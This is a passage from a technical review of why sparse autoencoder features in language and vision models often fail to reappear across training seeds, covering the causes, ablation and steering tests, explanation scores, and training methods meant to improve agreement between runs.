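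They then built a toy model to test whether a shared region is enough to make features unstable. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 point in generic directions and 20 lie in one plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight features. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary violates the spark condition. TopK SAEs trained from several seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost every time, while the features matched to the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25.

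Rotation within the plane can't explain a figure that low. With four perpendicular arrows, as on the map, any direction is within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine of at least 0.71 and counts as a match. Even if the other run had three evenly spaced arrows, about three quarters of random directions would match one. Many of the learned features must point partly out of the plane, perhaps because a few features are enough to cover it and the rest are surplus. Rotation is a more plausible cause of failed matches in larger regions, because two random directions in ten dimensions reach a cosine of 0.7 less than 1% of the time.

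The toy model also shows that the data can contain enough information to identify the features even when SAE training misses them. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable feature was active. They added that feature's direction to the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct, which should give roughly one of the true directions in the plane. Grouping the results into 20 clusters brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. This isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing that there are 20 features to find, and retraining the encoder around the corrected directions didn't improve the reconstruction.

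A shared region can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it produces all the unstable features in real language models.

### Concepts that form curves

Paulo and Belrose (2025) suggested a related cause. Some concepts may not correspond to directions at all, and each run might approximate them with a different set of directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using "manifold" loosely to mean a curved line or surface with few dimensions. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for the days of the week form a loop, and that years, ages, temperatures and colours form other smooth shapes. Moving an activation along such a shape, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

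An SAE can represent a loop in several ways. It can use a small fixed group of features whose combinations reach every point on the loop, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Or it can tile the loop, with each feature covering one stretch. They call this shattering if the tiles barely overlap and dilution if many redundant features overlap. The fixed group can also use different axes, and the tiles can begin and end at different points. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different starting weights may therefore lead to "different but equally valid decompositions".

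Their experiments support the claim that SAEs tile. They trained five types of SAE on Llama and counted how many features it took to reconstruct each shape. Accuracy kept improving as the number of features rose well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which points to dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so activate once every ten years, and others that respond to the decade.

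The main experiments don't compare dictionaries from different seeds, so the link to seeds is an argument from geometry. It also can't explain much disagreement between runs on a simple flat loop. If two runs cut the same loop into twelve tiles but start at different points, each tile's direction is within 15 degrees of one in the other run (a cosine of at least 0.97), so the shift would hardly affect the measured overlap. The account works better for shapes that occupy more dimensions, or for features that combine part of one shape with something unrelated.

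Even then, comparing decoder directions could miss the correspondence. Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways of grouping features that belong to the same shape. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, while measures of which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked best. Two runs might therefore represent the days of the week equally well with groups of features that one-to-one matching would treat as mostly unrelated.

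### Very large activations

Language models produce a few activations with enormous values in a few dimensions, typically at particular tokens such as the first. These "massive activations" are linked to attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, reports that in the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

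PC1 is the same in every run, since the activations are. The SAE's way of rebuilding it isn't. Suppose an activation is 10 units along the PC1 direction $v$. One feature pointing along $v$ can reconstruct it with strength 10. So can two features that point partly along $v$ and partly along some perpendicular direction $u$:

$$10\,v = 7.07\,\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} + 7.07\,\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so $u$ could be any perpendicular direction. If $u$ in one run is at right angles to $u$ in another, the two runs' features have a cosine of only 0.5 and don't count as matches. TopK limits how many features are active but doesn't penalize how strongly they activate, so both solutions have the same loss.

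These features dominate the top ranks under a common measure of importance, which is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when a feature is set to zero. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In five of the ten models, including GPT-2, 89% to 95% of the top 50 had no match, compared with 37% to 53% of the whole dictionary. Removing one of these features does so much damage mainly because the perpendicular parts no longer cancel. Removing only a feature's perpendicular part, while leaving its contribution to PC1 in place, reproduced 88% to 100% of the harm in the four models tested.

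The study also tested the cause directly by adding a penalty on total strength to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. In the example, such a penalty should favour the single feature, which has a total strength of 10, over the pair, which has a total of 14.1. The penalty raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. This is strong evidence that separate TopK runs had been settling on different but equally good solutions. The hard limit on active features was still in place, so the discontinuity can't have prevented these features from matching.

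With the penalty, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, whereas the example predicts a fall towards one. But 72% of them now had a match in other runs, up from 3%, and the perpendicular parts of the top features also agreed. The penalty seems to break ties more generally than by favouring one feature along PC1. That could help explain why SAEs with an L1 penalty agree so well on GPT-2, but not why they agreed so poorly in Song and colleagues' experiments.

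Doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary left the number of features that split up PC1 almost unchanged, so a lack of features doesn't explain the effect. The effect depends on how dominant PC1 is. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features had a match without any change to the training.

Massive activations explain why many of the features that look most important don't reappear in other runs, but they explain little of the disagreement across the whole dictionary. The features that split up PC1 are only about 1% of live features. Even when the study removed PC1 from the activations before training, only 44% to 68% of all features had a match in another run, depending on the model.

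## What the features that do not return do

A feature that appears in only one run could still be important to the network, or removing it might make almost no difference. The most direct test is to remove features and measure the damage.

### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues did this for the stable features in their GPT-2 dictionary, which reappear in at least 95% of other runs, and the unstable ones, which reappear in at most 5%. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, so removing an equal number of them would do less damage for that reason alone. To compensate, the researchers compared removing $N$ stable features with removing $4N$ unstable ones. They picked the features at random and made ten draws for each $N$.

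Gerasimov and colleagues removed features by setting their strengths to zero and leaving the others unchanged. They then measured the explained variance and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Removing $4N$ unstable features barely changed the explained variance and made the predictions only modestly worse. Removing far fewer stable features worsened both measures much more. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't quantify the difference.

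The factor of four more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Four times 0.18% is 0.72%, so the unstable removals silenced about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable ones, which strengthens the result. But the factor does not correct for how strongly features activate. Stable features reach high values more often, which must account for some of the extra damage.

The experiment also didn't test intermediate features, which return in between 5% and 95% of runs and make up more than half of the features missing from a typical second run. The averages imply that about 38 of a typical token's 64 active features are stable, about 3 are unstable, and about 23 are intermediate.

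A feature with a small average effect can also have a large effect on particular tokens. If removing a feature raises the next-token loss by 0.5 on the 0.18% of tokens where it is active, the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0009. The masking result therefore shows that unstable features contribute little to predicting text in general, but a particular one could still matter a lot on the few tokens that activate it.

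This result is hard to reconcile with *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that 47 of the 50 GPT-2 features whose removal hurt prediction most had no match in another run. Each dictionary has only a few dozen such features, but a random draw of several hundred unstable features should still have included some of them, and removing them should have visibly hurt prediction. One possible explanation is that Gerasimov and colleagues standardise the activations before training, which may shrink the massive ones.

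Unstable features probably contribute something to reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary out of features that often return and trained it briefly, some of its features moved towards directions that return less often. Training lowers the reconstruction error, so these directions are probably useful and not just products of the random start. But unstable features can't replace the stable ones. After the same short training, a dictionary built from the features least likely to return reconstructed worse than one that started from random weights.

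### Readable features without a counterpart

Paulo and Belrose asked whether people could understand the features that failed to match. For every feature in two of their Pythia dictionaries, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read 40 texts that activated the feature and wrote a short explanation. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8.

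Features that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its partner in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and an explanation about single characters inside longer words. Another feature, which responded to definite articles and other common words in formal legal language, scored 0.91, and its partner had a cosine similarity of 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples because the feature's explanation was good and its partner's was bad, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are. Most features with poor matches had low or average scores.

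A third unmatched feature from the first run responded to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations (0.85). The first run had evidently divided this kind of text among several features, and the second may have divided it differently, so the examples also do not show that the second run failed to represent legal citations.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found many readable features in their unstable group. About 1,000 of its roughly 1,600 features had an explanation score above 0.7, compared with about 6,500 of roughly 8,600 stable features (64% and 77%, if they scored every feature). This threshold is lenient. By the paper's description, 12 of the 14 test texts for each feature apparently activate it, so always answering "yes" would score 0.86. Perfect scores separate the groups better and were 4.5 times as common among stable features.

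Unstable features also tend to respond to the spelling of a word, such as "Tor" or "wr" at its start, while stable ones more often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%. The contrast fades quickly as stability increases, and among features that return in 5% to 10% of runs, each word appears in about 21% of explanations.

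After seeing 50 labelled explanations from each group, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones with 88% accuracy, using only the explanations. This could be useful to someone who has only one dictionary, but the test used equal numbers of features from the two extremes of stability. In the full dictionary, stable features outnumber unstable ones by more than five to one. If the error rate were 12% in both groups, about four in ten of the features labelled unstable would really be stable, even before counting the intermediate ones.

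A feature that responds to spelling can still affect the network's output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that activate on only one vocabulary token, deleting them at every layer of six language models. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, the deletion lowered the model's score for that token. The lasting effect varied with the SAE collection. With the Llama Scope SAEs, the token recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so other features apparently carried much of the same information. The study didn't sort features by whether they return, but it supports the caution about averages because it shows that a very narrow feature can have a clear effect on one token.

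### Good explanations from an untrained network

A high explanation score means that a short description predicts when a feature activates. A feature can score high when no other run finds it, and even when it comes from an untrained network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model explain 100 features sampled from each SAE, then tested whether a language model could use each explanation to tell tokens that activate the feature from tokens that don't. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The difference was larger for small models, where the random versions scored relatively low.

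As a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores fell almost to chance. This suggests why SAEs on random networks look interpretable. A network with random weights still receives the same vector every time a token appears, so an SAE can learn a feature that activates on one word, and that word accurately explains the feature. Features from the random networks did concentrate on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

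Heap and colleagues argue that an average explanation score can't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in untrained ones. They don't rule out that SAEs do find more. Explanation scores need a comparison with an untrained network for the same reason that cosine similarities need a random baseline.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2. These SAEs could still reach high explanation scores, although the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed. This may be because the dictionary has only 16,384 features, while GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If most features respond to one or a few tokens, each run may cover a different selection of tokens, and every feature will still be easy to explain.

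An interpretable feature therefore won't necessarily return in a retrained dictionary, though in trained networks interpretable features tend to be the ones that return. The explanation of the Supreme Court feature supports a claim about when that feature activates, but it isn't evidence that a retrained dictionary would contain it.

### Does a matched feature have the same effect?

Even when a feature has a match, removing the match might change the network differently than removing the original feature would. Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A vision encoder divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which it updates layer by layer. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds. The SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty and learned from the activations on 4,000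 photographs.

The test has four steps:

1. Take a feature from one SAE and find its one-to-one match in another, using decoder directions.
2. Subtract the feature's contribution from every vector at the layer, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the encoder's output.
3. Do the same with the match, whose strength on each patch comes from the second SAE's own encoder.
4. Compare the two changes on 500 images that neither SAE trained on.

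If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over the images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. A change in exactly the right direction but at half the size just passes. A change of the right size passes if it is within about 29 degrees of the right direction. If removing the match did nothing at all, the error would be 1.

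Matching the 128 features sampled from each of the five SAEs to features in the other four gives 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, a match is close if its decoder and encoder cosines are both above 0.7.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Close matches, of 2,560 pairs | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
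| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Share of close matches that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Control: random decoder directions, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control: SAEs trained on random data, of 2,560 | not run | 0 | 1 |
| Control: matches swapped among features, of 1,536 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removals carry over far more often than they would by chance, since only one control pair passes in any setting. The counts also barely changed on 500 new images (316, 1,045 and 1,783). The order of the settings doesn't depend on the choice of 0.25 as the limit. The lowest and highest pass rates are 16% and 75% with a limit of 0.5, and 7.5% and 61% with a limit of 0.1.

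Every pair that passed was a close match, so most of the spread between 12% and 70% comes from how many features had a close match. The rest comes from close matches that failed, as 208 of 512 did in layer 6 of DINOv2.

### Why close matches fail

Two features make the same contribution to a layer only if they point the same way, activate on the same patches and do so equally strongly. Li combines these conditions into an error at the layer itself, before the rest of the network runs:

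$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. The usual test for a match uses $c$ and the encoder rows, but not $\rho$ or $r$.

If $c$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9 and the features are equally strong, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is too high to pass. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51, even if the two features activate on exactly the same patches and have the best possible ratio of strengths. A threshold of 0.7 is reasonable for deciding whether two features are related, but far too low for predicting that removing either one will have the same effect. When Li fitted a rule on separate pairs to predict passes from cosines alone, the best threshold for the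 decoder cosine was 0.96.

Li checked how much the activations matter by copying each SAE and shuffling the encoder rows among the features, leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed because the matched features activated on different patches.

Li doesn't divide the 208 failures by cause, but differences in where the features activate probably account for many of them. In layer 6 of DINOv2, the cosine between strengths predicted the outcome about as well as the full formula. Among 2,560 pairs on the fresh images, the cosine was wrong on 41 and the full formula on 42. The ratio of strengths alone was wrong on 1,102.

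Later layers can also turn a small difference into a large one. In the narrower DINOv2 setting, one pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on three separate sets of images. Such cases are rare. Across the three settings, the error at the layer gave the wrong prediction for 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs.

Li tested whether several features from the second SAE could together replace a missing one, using either a sum of up to eight features or a weighted sum of all of them. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to 345 in layer 6 of DINOv2 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the narrower setting. Among pairs without a close match, it made at most 11 pass in any setting. A fixed combination of the second SAE's features therefore can't replace most of the features it lacks. The two runs might still describe a shared region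 with different axes, because the right combination could then change from input to input.

The features that return also tend to do more, as they did in GPT-2. Li took the features whose removal carried over into all four other SAEs and compared how much variance they reconstruct with 200 random sets of the same size. In layer 6 of DINOv2 they reconstructed more than every random set for all five SAEs, and in SigLIP for four of the five. In the narrower setting, most features carry over, and those that do are no longer an unusually important group. They reconstructed more than every random set for only one SAE, and less than most random sets for two others.

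### How far this applies to language models

Li's percentages come from small SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on two vision encoders. The SAEs for layer 6 of DINOv2 are also unusually dense, with 552 features active per patch, compared with 64 per token in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs. The percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for a language model.

The reason that close directions are not enough is more general. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can vary independently. Two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. They also derive an approximation for the similarity of two features' effects on the output:

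$$\text{similarity of effect} \approx \rho \times \cos(J d_a,\, J d_b)$$

As in Li's formula, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' strengths. $J$ is a matrix that approximates what the rest of the network does to a small change, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the decoder directions. The approximation assumes that removing a feature makes a small change and that $J$ is the same for every input, which is at best roughly true of a language model. Under those assumptions, two features can't be more alike in effect than they are in activation, however close their directions are.

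The formula also allows the reverse case, where $J$ sends two perpendicular directions to the same output. The features then have the same effect even though comparing their directions finds no match. Li found no such case, but the test wasn't designed to find one, because Li chose every partner by its direction or by its contribution at the edited layer. Some features that seem missing from a second dictionary could therefore have a counterpart there with the same effect.

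Earlier results suggest that many features that count as shared in language models would fail Li's test. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of stable Pythia features and their best matches. At that correlation ($\rho = 0.90$) and with equal strengths, a feature would need a decoder cosine of about 0.97 to pass at the layer. Matched features in Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia averaged about 0.83. The comparison is rough because the correlation and the average cosine come from different SAEs.

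### Steering, ablation and circuits

An experiment on one feature of a released dictionary remains valid for those weights, even if the feature does not appear under other seeds. Seed dependence affects the further claim that the feature is a unit of the network, one that another SAE would also find with the same effect. How much evidence that claim needs depends on the kind of experiment.

Ablation, as in Li's test, depends on where a feature is active as well as on its direction, so a high decoder cosine is weak evidence that an ablation result will carry over. A group with two dictionaries and a set of activations can quickly compute the error at the layer. For layer 6 of DINOv2, this took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds to run the later layers. Li suggests using this error as a screen and saving the full test for edits whose final effect matters.

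Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation while the model generates text. If the experimenter sets a fixed strength, it doesn't matter when the feature would normally activate, so a match in direction should be better evidence that two features have the same effect under steering than under ablation. The sign of the direction still matters. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of small artificial models, the first version of the steering code assumed that every matched feature pointed the same way as the true one. In one test model the match pointed the opposite way, and the measured effect of steering was exactly zero until the code accounted for the sign. Studies that match features by absolute cosine could run into the same problem.

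A feature's explanation score is a poor predictor of whether steering with it will work. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with 300 features from an ordinary TopK SAE, using three prompts for each, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the text moved towards the concept in the explanation. Steering succeeded in only 6.3% of cases, and the correlation between a feature's explanation score and its success was just 0.06. Features from an SAE trained with a weight penalty, which shared far more of its features between seeds, succeeded in 13.0% of cases. That figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid explanation, and counting them as failures lowers it to 8.0%. The experiment also didn't compare shared with unshared features inside one SAE, so it is weak evidence that reproducible features steer better.

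Claims about circuits are the most vulnerable to seed dependence, because they name several features and the connections between them. If each of five features had a 70% chance of appearing in a second dictionary, and the chances were independent, all five would appear only 17% of the time. Stable features may well occur together in circuits, which would improve the odds. The second dictionary may also describe the same computation with different features, so a circuit's absence from it doesn't show that the original account of the network was wrong.

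Researchers often build circuits from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their starting weights. In most configurations, more than half of the features that returned across seeds corresponded to single MLP neurons, and widening the transcoder added few new features that returned. A circuit made of such features may therefore consist largely of neurons, which researchers could have studied without training a transcoder.

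## Training methods meant to make runs agree

Two training runs can end with similar dictionaries because they started from the same one and stayed close to it, or because they started far apart and converged. Only convergence is evidence that the activations determine the features. Researchers have proposed many ways to make runs agree more, but most of the gain from one of the best-known methods came from giving the runs a common starting point.

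### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can point a decoder direction anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict each direction to a weighted average of real activations. They first sort the activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and store the cluster centres as the rows of a fixed matrix $C$. Training then learns how to mix them:

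$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is one feature's direction. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to one. The matrix $\Lambda$ lets a direction move a short distance from its mixture of cluster centres, because the centres don't reach the most extreme activations.

On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.542 for TopK SAEs to 0.927 for archetypal SAEs, while explained variance hardly changed (89.5% and 89.3%). Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects each and looked for the feature that best detected each object. The best feature was right 94% of the time on average in archetypal SAEs, compared with 81% in TopK SAEs.

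Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the runs behind the 0.927 didn't start independently. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so every direction begins exactly at a cluster centre. Two runs that share $C$ therefore begin with identical dictionaries, and only the encoder weights and the order of the data differ. Their final agreement could simply mean that training moved the directions very little. With a learning rate of zero, two such runs would agree perfectly without having learned anything.

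To test this, Brzozowski and Chung used the same cluster centres as the starting directions for an ordinary TopK SAE. The table shows their distances converted to average cosine similarities.

| Training method | Agreement, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Agreement, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
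| TopK, shared start | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start beat the archetypal SAE on both agreement and reconstruction. The archetypal constraint is therefore not needed for high agreement, and on Pythia it made reconstruction much worse. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs with the constraint switched off, which gave exactly the same figures as the last row. As they point out, the figures had to match because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres.

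They then trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from independent starts, drawing $W$ and $\Lambda$ at random for each run. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest neighbour in the other run (one minus the cosine) had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it had fallen to 0.17. The archetypal runs did converge, but more slowly. It's unclear where they would end up, because 50 million tokens is a short run and random mixtures of thousands of cluster centres may be a poor place to start.

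Brzozowski and Chung also found that a large average activation distorts the measurement, because every cluster centre then points partly along it and any two centres look alike. The cosine between two centres averaged 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia, and fell to about zero once they subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would have removed the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. Their own runs subtract the average, which may be one reason their archetypal SAEs agreed less (0.757) than the published ones.

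These experiments cover one class of images (rabbits), one layer of Pythia and one group of settings. They explain the agreement in the reference set-up, but they don't prove that the constraint never helps, and they don't bear on the collage results. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstruction, which is consistent with the low explained variance on Pythia.

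A shared start can still be useful as a convention. If a group publishes its starting directions, another group that retrains from them will get a dictionary that is easier to compare with the original, with slightly worse reconstruction. But a feature may reappear only because both runs began in the same place, and a third group that computes its own cluster centres might not find it.

### Training several SAEs together

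Mutual feature regularisation, from Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trains $N$ SAEs side by side and penalises them for being different:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\mathrm{MMCS}(W^{(i)},W^{(j)})\bigr)$$

MMCS is the average nearest-neighbour cosine similarity, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also restarts an SAE whose features are too often inactive early in training.

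The idea came from artificial data, in which features that two ordinary SAEs shared were more likely to resemble a true feature (a correlation of 0.625). In some runs, however, about 15 of an SAE's 512 features closely matched features in the other SAE but none of the true features. Marks and colleagues report that this group disappeared with their method.

On GPT-2 they trained five SAEs together, each with a different number of active features. Reconstruction error fell by 17.5% for the sparsest SAE, with 6 active features, but rose by about 9% for the one with 30. (The paper's headline improvement of 21% for the sparsest SAE divides by the new error instead of the old one.)

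When SAEs are trained together with a loss that rewards agreement, their agreement isn't evidence of reproducibility. Five SAEs trained this way count as one run. Testing reproducibility would require comparing two groups trained separately from different initializations, which Marks and colleagues didn't do. The method also multiplies the training compute by the number of SAEs.

### Penalties on the weights

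Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty acts only on the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M from three independent seeds. With the penalty, the share of live features that met the strict shared-feature rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also killed most of the dictionary's features, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive with 40 active features per token. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. On the looser test, which requires only a decoder cosine above 0.7, the share rose from just under 10% to about 50%. If both percentages refer to live features, the number passing fell by roughly half, from about 1,600 to about 850.

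The unpenalised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features under the same strict rule, so the penalty brought these SAEs to roughly the level other researchers reach without it. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a smaller effective dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, but they left that comparison to later work.

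### Linking the encoder to the decoder

An ordinary SAE learns a feature's encoder row $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ separately. If an activation consists only of feature $i$ at strength 5, then $h = 5d_i$. Ignoring biases, the encoder computes a strength of $w_i \cdot h = 5\,(w_i \cdot d_i)$, which is correct only if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that in trained SAEs, $w_i \cdot d_i$ is close to 1 for many features and near zero for a second cluster. Features in the second cluster tended to have no counterpart in other SAEs and to be harder to explain.

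Aligned training forces the product to equal 1 for every feature. It learns an unrestricted vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i$$

The method adds no new setting to tune. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, it improved reconstruction at most sparsity levels and left almost no dead features, whereas around 20% of features were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features.

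Agreement between seeds also improved on Gemma, in dictionaries with about 65,000 features. Brzozowski and Chung plot the improvement over the course of training but don't state its size in the main text. Some of it may come from having fewer dead features, since dead features lower the average however well the live ones agree. Aligned training takes little enough compute to be worth trying anyway, but a comparison restricted to live features would show how much it improves their agreement.

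### Putting the features in order

Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that the first part of the dictionary can reconstruct activations without the rest, for a handful of cut-off points. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends this to every cut-off. Its loss is a weighted average of the reconstruction errors from using only the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on. The most useful features should therefore come first, so a feature's position in the dictionary would be comparable across runs.

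On artificial data with 100 true features, the ordered SAEs agreed better with each other than ordinary ones did (0.664 against 0.572) and much better with the true features (0.814 against 0.479). The ordinary SAEs agreed more with each other than with the true features, so they must have shared some errors. Like the false matches that Marks and colleagues found, these shared errors show that a reproducible feature can still be wrong.

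The gain carried over only partly to Gemma 2 2B, where Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 features, with slightly worse reconstruction, and compared checkpoints with similar losses. The order of the features was more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. Agreement was higher only in the early part of the dictionary, up to a point between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features.

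Another option is to change what counts as reconstruction error. The usual loss gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary, and Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that many unstable features lie there. They gave those directions more weight, using

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

where $r$ is the error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 measures the error in each direction relative to how much the activations vary there, so an error of a given size counts for more where they barely vary. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable features, but explained variance fell substantially.

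### Letting strengths be negative

Most SAEs need two features to represent opposite directions, because a feature's strength can't be negative. Nelson and colleagues tested a version of TopK that keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both directions. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, and varied the seed for both the starting weights and the training.

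On Pythia 160M, this change raised the average absolute cosine similarity between matched features from 0.813 to 0.873. Of the matched features active in either run on a given input, the share active in both rose from 40% to 63%. Reconstruction error grew by about 7%. On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.836 to 0.862, but the share of features active in both runs barely changed (51.9% to 52.4%), and reconstruction error grew by 8%.

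Nelson and colleagues then added a penalty meant to keep features that are active together close to perpendicular, as their theory of unique solutions requires. Average cosines fell slightly on both networks, so the simpler change gave the best agreement between dictionaries. The overlap between active features fell to 53% on Pythia but rose to 59% on DINOv2.

Negative strengths may make features harder to interpret, because one label has to cover two opposite kinds of input. Zeroing a feature also no longer removes one concept cleanly. On a benchmark that measures how well zeroing features removes a misleading signal from a classifier, the score dropped from 0.381 to 0.330.

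### Solving for the strengths

An ordinary encoder guesses all the feature strengths in one step. *Beyond SAEs* presents a method called ConSDL, which has no encoder and finds the strengths for each activation $x$ by solving a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{a\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-W_{dec}\,a-b_{dec}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Each training step has three stages:

1. An iterative solver finds the strengths $a$. It repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error, then pulls them towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.
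2. A second solver keeps the same active features but recomputes their strengths without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. The dictionary is adjusted to lower the reconstruction error, with an added penalty when two features active on the same input point in very similar directions.

Some methods solve for feature strengths during training because a poor guess by the encoder also misdirects the training of the dictionary. In one test on synthetic data, ReLU SAEs had learned nearly the right directions, but the encoder's feature strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for the strengths with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.98. When the dictionary was wrong, solving for the strengths hardly helped, so the solver has to be part of training from the start.

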